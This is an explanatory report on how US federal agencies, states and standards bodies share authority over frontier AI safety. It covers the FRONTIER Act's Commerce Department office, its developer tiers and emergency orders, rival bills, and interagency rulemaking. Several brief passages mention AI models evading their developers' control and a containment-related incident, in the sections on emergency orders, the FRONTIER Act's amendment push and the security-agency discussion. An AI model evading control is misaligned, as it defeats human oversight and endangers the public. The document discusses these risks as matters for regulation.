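# How federal agencies, states and private bodies share the work of setting AI safety standards in the United States

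## Who can set AI safety rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on the safety of advanced AI, and no single agency is responsible for regulating it. The work is divided among the Commerce Department, which writes voluntary standards and tests models; several security agencies; the regulators of particular products, such as medical devices and cars; the fifty states; and private organizations that write technical standards. Some of these bodies can fine a company or keep its product off the market, while others can only publish advice that companies are free to ignore.

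Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators usually define them by the computing power used to train them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison of state laws with a federal draft, gives the usual threshold as 10^26 computational operations.

### Where the power to bind comes from

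A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The statute that creates the agency defines what it may regulate and how it may penalize violations. If the agency goes further, a company can sue, and it is more likely to win since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that tried to extend an old law to frontier models would therefore be taking a real legal risk.

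Presidents face a similar limit. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) explains that an executive order is a directive to executive branch officials and must cite the authority behind it. A president can order a federal laboratory to design a safety test, but needs a statute to make a private company take it.

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, shows how this works in practice. It was the broadest federal attempt so far to govern AI, and most of it consisted of instructions to agencies. Its main demand on developers was that they report very large training runs, and the results of their safety tests, to the government. For that Biden had to borrow the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supply for national defense. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to put the reporting on a regular schedule,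 but never finished it. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump rescinded the order. (Repealing a statute would have taken a vote in both houses of Congress.)

Four kinds of instrument appear in this field, and they differ a good deal in force.

- A rule, or regulation, is binding. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final text, and anyone who breaks it can face penalties. In 2024, for instance, the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule against fake consumer reviews, which covers reviews that a company generates with AI and attributes to customers who do not exist.
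- Guidance is an agency's account of how it reads the law and what it would like to see. It binds no one. The Food and Drug Administration published guidance in December 2024 on how the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can get planned software updates cleared in advance. A maker may take another route, provided that it still meets the statute.
- A technical standard is an agreed specification or method. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets out how an organization should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. It has no legal force until a law, a rule or a contract adopts it.
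- A voluntary agreement is a promise. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of safety standards that, in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), were "morally binding." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the commitments. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out.

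Voluntary standards and promises can sometimes have legal consequences. If a buyer writes a technical standard into a contract, the supplier has to meet it. A company that signs a public promise and quietly breaks it might also face a legal claim that it deceived its customers, whether or not the promise itself was enforceable. It is doubtful how far such a claim could apply to a promise as general as "board oversight".

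### The bodies involved

The federal regulators with the most power over companies mostly work under statutes older than modern AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices may go on sale, and software that reads scans can count as a device. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Each agency can bind an AI developer only within its own sector, so neither has authority over a general-purpose model that nobody has built into a device or a vehicle.

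The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader authority because its statute forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices across most of the economy. It usually acts after harm has occurred, by suing or settling. It cannot require companies to get its safety approval before releasing a new model.

The Commerce Department is the center of federal work on AI standards, but the staff who do that work can compel almost nothing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory and standards agency inside the department, develops voluntary standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers agree to hand over. The department has one unit with enforcement power, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports such as advanced chips. But export law governs who may receive a technology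 and barely addresses whether the technology is safe to use in the United States.

Three other agencies have acquired AI work through a presidential order of June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, sets out who leads on what:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads on a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.
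- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues Binding Operational Directives to protect civilian federal systems.

The directives' name misleads people, because they bind civilian federal agencies but not AI developers. CISA can offer developers help and advice. The order that gave the NSA and the Treasury their new tasks is addressed to officials, so it gives neither of them any general power over developers.

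White House offices steer all of these agencies. The Office of Management and Budget controls spending plans and sets terms for agency purchases. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews major draft rules before agencies issue them. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director coordinate policy. None of these offices regulates companies directly, but purchasing terms can affect any developer that wants government contracts.

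Unlike a federal agency, a state legislature needs no grant of power from Congress. It can pass laws on almost any subject unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it, and the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can take violators to court. States are therefore the most flexible source of binding AI law in the country, but also the most exposed to changes in federal policy.

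Private standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE, can only advise. Their committees draw heavily on experts from industry, which is a large part of why companies use their standards.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the end of 2026

Over these three years, federal policy moved away from what the Congressional Research Service calls AI safety (its example is encoding alignment with human values) and toward security, above all against cyberattacks. Meanwhile, states began to pass their own frontier AI laws.

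- October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST days later.
- August 2024: The institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.
- January 2025: Trump rescinded Biden's order and, on January 23, signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
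- June 2025: The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI.
- July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law.
- December 2025: New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. The same month Trump signed an order on state AI laws, which the Federal Register printed as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
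- June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of some models before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad federal law, the Great American AI Act.
- July 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part of that draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.
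- September 2026: Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord. On the same day he ordered agencies to change what they call the technology.
- November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress.

Under Executive Order 14434, the September order on terminology, agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI," which affects how anyone reads or searches federal documents from then on. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the change covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words.

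The new name did not change the legal meaning or any agency's powers. Under the order, SI includes whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The name can cause confusion because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, while a federal notice about SI may concern an ordinary chatbot. Wiley Rein also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

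Agencies have adopted the new term unevenly. NIST announced that it was updating its communications, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported on December 6 that some agencies were still writing "AI." The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. If Congress enacted a wider or narrower definition, some federal laws could cover different systems.

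### The position in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI models, though companies that train them are subject to general laws, such as those on fraud, product safety and privacy. The outgoing Republican-led Congress concentrated on promoting AI and declined to pass restrictive legislation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

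Federal testing of AI models is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Congressional Research Service says this could fall short if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too brief to find the dangers. NIST's earlier agreements with the two companies also had gaps: they left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for telling the public about the tests.

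The same briefing, however, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, though it does not give the legal basis. The suspension suggests that developers may have less freedom to refuse in practice than the text of the order implies, at least where officials see a threat to national security.

Binding law written specifically for frontier models comes from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a basic design, described by the Future of Privacy Forum. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and who inside the company is responsible. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. Critical safety incidents must be reported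 to the state within 72 hours in New York. In California the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois is the third state in this group. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and the bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum made its comparison that June. The bill has New York's 72-hour deadline and $3 million ceiling for repeat violations, and it also requires independent third-party audits.

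These are mainly disclosure laws. None of the duties in the comparison requires official approval before a model is released, so even the strictest works quite differently from the FDA's control over medical devices.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bring much of this into federal law. Its sponsors say in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that it would require model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for bigger developers. The Commerce Department, which can now only request cooperation, would license the auditors. The sponsors also want a uniform national standard to replace differing state rules, and much of the controversy is about that proposal.

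The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It was introduced on July 23 and referred the same day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, was pressing for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He wanted to add language on containing AI systems after an incident that involved OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

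Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects this to bring more oversight of technology companies, since the majority party runs the committees and can issue subpoenas. AsiaOne reports plans for many bills on AI systems and data centers.

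Passing a statute is harder than holding hearings. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) observes that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill that only Democrats support will probably not become law before 2029. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, which gives a reintroduced version a better chance than most.

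## How laws assign a lead agency and supporting agencies

Any federal law on frontier AI has to put someone in charge of carrying it out, and Congress seldom picks a single agency. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of cooperation between agencies, cites a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver in which the average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies. In a typical law, two or three clauses give more than one body authority over the same activity.

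Laws can divide responsibility among agencies in ways that look strange. President Barack Obama once joked that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, cites the joke and notes that fifteen agencies have a role in food safety and twelve deal with exports.

Biber (2012) observes that there is always a trade-off between combining decisions on different issues in one agency and splitting them among several. A single agency can consider all the issues together and be held accountable for the result, but it may neglect issues outside its main mission. Splitting the work assigns a specialist agency to each issue, but someone then has to coordinate those agencies and resolve their disagreements.

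### Four ways to divide authority

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) sorts these arrangements into four types. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, based an official recommendation on the study. Freeman and Rossi write of "shared regulatory space" rather than redundancy because agencies in the same field often hold powers that are neighboring but not identical.

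- Overlapping functions. Congress gives essentially the same job to more than one agency, as when both the Justice Department and the FTC enforce antitrust law. The nearest AI case comes from a presidential order, not a statute. Under Executive Order 14409, a classified benchmark decides which models are "covered frontier models," meaning those whose hacking abilities pass a secret threshold. The Congressional Research Service names the NSA as leader of that work, while Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists the Treasury as co-leader.
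- Related assignments. Each agency has a distinct part of a larger field. The FDA, NHTSA and the FTC divide AI in this way.
- Interacting assignments. Agencies with different missions have to cooperate on a particular task. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses a dam, for example, the fish and wildlife agencies can require a passage for fish. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an outline that appears to come from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would have standards, energy, defense, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI together.
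- Concurrence. One agency cannot act until another agrees. The State Department negotiates nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries, but it needs the Energy Secretary's concurrence. The FRONTIER Act touches on concurrence only to rule it out, in a clause on emergency orders.

Most binding federal power over AI comes from agencies' authority over related matters, which leaves general-purpose models without a clear regulator. If a chatbot helps someone design a pathogen, there may be no medical device, vehicle or false advertisement to give the Food and Drug Administration, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration or the Federal Trade Commission jurisdiction. This gap is the practical reason nearly every frontier AI bill creates or designates a lead agency.

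### What the verbs mean

Once Congress has chosen a lead agency, the influence of the other agencies depends largely on which of a few verbs the law uses, listed here from weakest to strongest.

- Notify. The lead agency has to tell the other agency what it is doing, and can go ahead without waiting for a reply. Notice is worth more if some other right comes with it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who sues a developer must notify the U.S. Attorney General, who may then join the case.
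- Consult. The lead agency has to ask for a view and consider it, but may reject it. A court can usually check that the consultation took place. It will not ordinarily ask whether the other agency was satisfied.
- Coordinate. This is the vaguest of the verbs, and statutes often leave it undefined. It suggests that the agencies should avoid contradicting each other, but supplies no tie-breaker, so disputes tend to go up to the White House.
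- Obtain concurrence. The supporting agency has a veto. It can use the veto to bargain over the content of a decision, although it can't start the process itself.
- Act jointly. Each agency has a veto and also shares in the drafting. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the two federal markets regulators to define the word "swap" jointly, and they took two years.

The ranking is only a guide, because other parts of a statute can make a weak verb strong. Federal agencies merely "consult" wildlife officials under the Endangered Species Act, for instance. But the same act forbids them to jeopardize a listed species, so an agency that ignores the officials' opinion takes a serious legal risk, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Bennett v. Spear* in 1997. In an AI law, a duty to consult the NSA would carry more weight if the lead agency also had to publish its reasons for rejecting the advice.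 (It would carry less if the NSA's advice were itself too secret to discuss.)

Agencies often consult each other even when the law doesn't require it. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites research by Saito that found most joint policymaking between agencies is voluntary. A legal duty to consult matters most when the lead agency would rather not hear another agency's views.

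### The FRONTIER Act's lead office

As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would assign almost all of its duties to the Commerce Department. The bill, available on LegiScan, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, license the private organizations that assess the largest developers, collect incident reports, and register large developers. Most of the rules would be due within 180 days.

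*FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes this rule-making authority as "narrow". The list of subjects is narrow, but the discretion within a subject could be wide, since a rule could set the minimum requirements for a safety framework very low or very high.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office's whole legal basis is one line in the bill's definitions. The bill has no section establishing the office, authorizes no money for it and gives it no special power to hire experts. The Under Secretary could collect fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The president appoints and the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce, but this one would need neither step.

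The critique attributes the method of appointment to redrafting. The June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, gave most of these duties to the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing center. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, confirms that the Secretary would have appointed the director. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI, but it seems to have kept the method of appointment and applied it to a position with a more senior title.

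The appointment is probably constitutional. Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, broadly those who work under a superior's direction. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Health Secretary's appointments to a task force, partly because the Secretary could remove the members at will. The Under Secretary's appointment could likely pass a similar test because the Secretary who made it could fire the official. That power would also make the official dependent on the Secretary.

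The bill's one duty to consult is within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary about emergency orders. The bill does not require either official to consult the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department or any health agency. This gap is surprising because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and Commerce is not the government's main center of expertise on any of the first four. The Under Secretary would set up procedures for expert panels, but the panels would advise on licensing the private assessors, not on suspending a model.

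The bill also gives other parts of government a role, mostly after the Commerce Department has done its work, but no say in what the rules require. The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in could sue for penalties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on the market for private assessors.

### Which developers the bill covers

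The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier before. The financial tests cover a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computational operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
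| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed private organization for continuing assessment |

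A company must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory with rich investors could therefore spend $10 billion on training, sell nothing and remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework however capable its models became. The sponsors may not have intended this. The Secretary could still suspend the laboratory's models in an emergency, because that power covers all frontier developers.

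The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This makes sense for the financial thresholds, because inflation gradually brings smaller companies above a fixed dollar amount. It makes less sense for the computing power threshold, which may need to fall to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities as better algorithms let developers achieve them with fewer operations. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency and to choose thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, but it would not allow a lower threshold even if the evidence supported one.

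If a new training method cut the computing needed for a certain hacking ability by a factor of ten, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations would take 2 × 10^25. Its developer would not have to file a report under the act unless it had also trained a bigger model. Only Congress could close that gap. This restriction stops a regulator from extending its own reach to startups and universities, which is a real concern with any rule based on a technical number. Letting the regulator lower the threshold within a fixed range, after public comment, would meet much of that concern and would avoid the wait for a new statute.

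### Emergency orders

The bill gives its strongest power to the Secretary personally. If the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk," the Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, the model's release, or its use inside the company. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incidents count, such as a model helping with a weapon or evading control.

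The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first and let the developer respond afterward. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but must make a fresh finding each time.

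The timetable is tight for both sides. If a developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A Secretary who misses that deadline can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington could review a final order and set it aside if it were arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who broke an emergency order would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of each violation, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

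The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making the finding, before issuing a provisional order, and when deciding whether to lift an order. But under the bill, the Secretary's power does not depend on "the concurrence of the Under Secretary." The Secretary can therefore suspend the model over the objection of the Under Secretary, who has the technical staff, or decline to suspend it despite the Under Secretary's warning. As a modest check, the final finding must include a technical assessment that applies the Secretary's published methods for judging such risks, but only if the Secretary has published any.

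Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to suspend or restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed it. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force when the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model, the administration would have needed an order from the Commerce Secretary if it was acting on that ground.

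The clause protects developers from being stopped by whichever agency is most alarmed, and it lets them know whom to argue with. But an NSA analyst who discovered a dangerous capability would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary, who would have no legal duty to consult the NSA. The clause would not cover actions based on other grounds, such as a car recall or an ordinary export-license decision, and there would be lawsuits over which ground an agency had relied on.

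### The rival plans

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that changes the July design, according to Targeted News Service. The full text is still to come. The revision would put the work in an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. An assistant secretary normally ranks below an under secretary, but confirmation hearings would let senators examine the nominee's knowledge and ties to industry. The revision also partly addresses the complaint that the July bill hardly created an office.

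On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, another bipartisan plan. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors promise strong government oversight and an outside check on developers' work, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) doesn't name the agency that would hold those powers. They were still taking advice on the text and working with the committees of jurisdiction. The choice of agency can affect which committees have jurisdiction over a bill, so sponsors have some reason to settle it late.

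*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give the task to more agencies. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defense, intelligence, national security and health agencies would set a common scale of hazards and the safeguards for each level, and publish it within six months. The scale would follow the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks. The plan brings in the expertise that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. But six months is very little time for five or more kinds of agency to "work together" on a scale, and the framework's account of it doesn't make clear who decides if the intelligence agencies want a stricter level than NIST does.

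In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make the Energy Department the lead agency. The department would set up a testing program, and developers could not release an advanced system without taking part. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The department has some unusual advantages for this work because its laboratories run supercomputers, look after nuclear weapons and employ many scientists with security clearances. It has less experience regulating private software companies.

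The Commerce Department is still the most common choice for lead agency in current bills. A Senate bill in the previous Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there.

### Writing CAISI into law

A more modest group of bills would establish CAISI in law without addressing regulation. The Commerce Department created the center by its own decision and changed the center's name and emphasis in 2025 without asking Congress. A statute would make it harder for a later Secretary to close or redirect the center.

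On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) gives the Secretary three months to appoint a director with suitable experience. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June discussion draft included a similar measure, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Under that measure, the director would oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors.

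Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of critical technical experts the center could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

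A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending test for its top tier would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, more than 160 times CAISI's authorized budget. A testing body doesn't need to match the spending of the companies it tests, because running an evaluation costs far less than training a model, but it does need to pay people those companies would like to hire. According to the LessWrong critique, the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill dropped both provisions. The critique also mentions that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano recently left CAISI.

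Writing CAISI into law would not make it a regulator. According to the sponsors' summary of the June draft, the center's guidelines and standards are voluntary, although the draft also gave its director regulatory duties. Members who disagree about whether AI companies need binding rules can therefore support the June committee bill, which probably explains the unanimous vote.

### Which kind of agency should lead

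A standards body such as NIST is the obvious choice for measurement. Its staff know how to turn a vague worry into a repeatable test, and companies are used to sharing information with it. But a developer that voluntarily submits a model for testing may become more guarded if the same staff can fine it. The usual remedy is to keep testers and enforcers in separate offices, and the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary could help do that. However, the bill doesn't explain how the Under Secretary's office would relate to CAISI, so the new office might build a second testing staff while CAISI's was short of money.

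The arguments for using a security agency are that it can handle secrets and act quickly. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can help build a weapon may need to compare its answers with classified knowledge, and the NSA already has people with the necessary clearances. But a company can't easily contest a finding based on a threshold it isn't allowed to see, and outside researchers can't tell whether the test was any good. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence by exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at finding them. Its expertise is in cybersecurity, so it would need help with pathogens and perhaps with models that evade their developers' control.

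An independent commission would have several members with fixed terms, usually from both parties, and some protection from dismissal. In theory, this lets it make unpopular decisions about powerful companies. That protection has weakened. In March 2025, Trump removed both Democratic members of the FTC without accusing them of misconduct. A commission is also slow in an emergency because its members must deliberate and vote, though Congress could let the chair issue short-term provisional orders.

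A new agency could be built around AI from the start, with its own pay scale and no older mission to protect, but it would spend its first years finding offices and staff. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. Frontier models change every few months, so a three-year wait would be a serious drawback. The LessWrong critique makes the same point about the much smaller office in the FRONTIER Act, which would have to find a leader, hire people and finish its main rules within 180 days.

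The strongest objection to giving the Commerce Department the lead role is that it exists largely to promote American business. In July 2025, Trump directed it to run a program promoting exports of American AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would also decide whether one of these systems was too dangerous to operate, and would either hear the developer's objections or choose the officer who did.

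Federal agencies with a double mission have raised this concern before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until 1974, when Congress broke it up and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Minerals Management Service leased offshore oil tracts, collected the revenue and policed drilling safety. The Interior Department split it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. In both cases, administrations of different parties decided that a single agency could not be trusted with both missions. The cases don't prove that a double mission causes accidents. Single-purpose regulators also fail, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's critics blame it for making reactors slow and costly to build.

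Moving the lead to another department would not necessarily solve the problem. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, so it also has a stake in the technology's success. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are customers. Almost any existing department with enough expertise to judge frontier models also wants to use them, which is the best argument for a separate body, despite the delay in setting one up.

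Adding more agencies to the decision also has drawbacks. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that laws requiring coordination can blur who in the executive branch is accountable and can make agencies more independent of the president. That independence may appeal to people who fear that a White House will protect favored companies, but not to those who want voters to know whom to blame. By contrast, Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, suggest that Congress should have considered more overlap among bank regulators, to stop banks from choosing the weakest one as their sole supervisor. An AI developer couldn't shop around this way under the FRONTIER Act, because it would face only one federal regulator for catastrophic risk. But if that regulator were weak, no other federal agency could step in with an emergency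 order.

Stronger wording could help if it bound the right people. Requiring the Under Secretary's concurrence would add little, because the Secretary could dismiss an Under Secretary who refused. Requiring the Secretary to consult the NSA, the Energy Department and the health agencies, and to tell Congress when overriding them, would bring in outside expertise without giving anyone a veto in an emergency. The bill already requires the Secretary to send each emergency order to several congressional committees within three days, so the Secretary could include the dissenting advice with the order, using a classified annex where necessary. This would not cover a decision to do nothing, because there would be no order to send.

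## How agencies work together while writing a rule

The FRONTIER Act would not require the Commerce Department to consult any other agency when it writes its safety rules, but several agencies would probably see the drafts anyway. The White House circulates important draft rules across the government before an agency may publish them, and officials in different agencies often consult each other long before that.

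If Congress passed the bill as introduced, the new Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. A framework has to cover the protection of unreleased model weights, so the rule would have to address how well companies must guard them. The NSA knows a good deal about how foreign governments steal such files, CISA helps companies defend their networks, and the FTC has sued many companies over careless data security. The Under Secretary could legally publish a rule that all three agencies disliked, but doing so would not be easy.

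### From first draft to court

The Under Secretary's staff would write the first draft and choose who saw it. Other agencies would have their best chance to change the rule at this stage, because only the staff's superiors could stop the draft and nobody would have defended it in public yet. In June 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States advised agencies to seek input as early as practicable from other agencies with related powers or relevant expertise, and to tell them why if it rejects their advice (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2026). Most such contact is informal and depends on officials who already know each other, and a new office would have few of those relationships.

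Secret evidence would be especially difficult to handle. Agencies can generally take policy advice from each other in private, but a court may expect an agency to publish the critical facts behind a rule so that the public can challenge them. If the NSA showed Commerce classified evidence that a widely used defense fails, Commerce would need an unclassified version or other evidence for the same point. ACUS suggests publishing a redacted document or a separate factual summary. If an agency can't disclose the advice at all, it should still explain the main insights it drew from that advice.

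Next the draft would go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to submit "significant" rules, including those that raise novel legal or policy issues. A first federal safety rule for frontier models would almost certainly qualify. OIRA sends the draft to other agencies and White House offices, collects their objections and negotiates changes. Companies and advocacy groups can also ask to meet with OIRA. The agency cannot publish the rule until OIRA finishes its review, and OIRA can return the draft for reconsideration. If two agencies still disagree, the dispute goes to the president, or to the vice president acting at the president's request.

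OIRA can hold up a rule that Congress ordered, although no statute gives it a veto. A 2025 order adds another obstacle by requiring agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, unless the law prevents it.

Once OIRA clears the proposal, the agency publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then comment, and other agencies occasionally do. A comment can't stop a rule, but the agency has to answer the significant ones, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

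The staff then revise the text. They can't add a requirement that readers of the proposal could not have foreseen without holding another round of comment. The final rule goes back to OIRA and normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if its economic effects are very large. Congress can cancel the rule by passing a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

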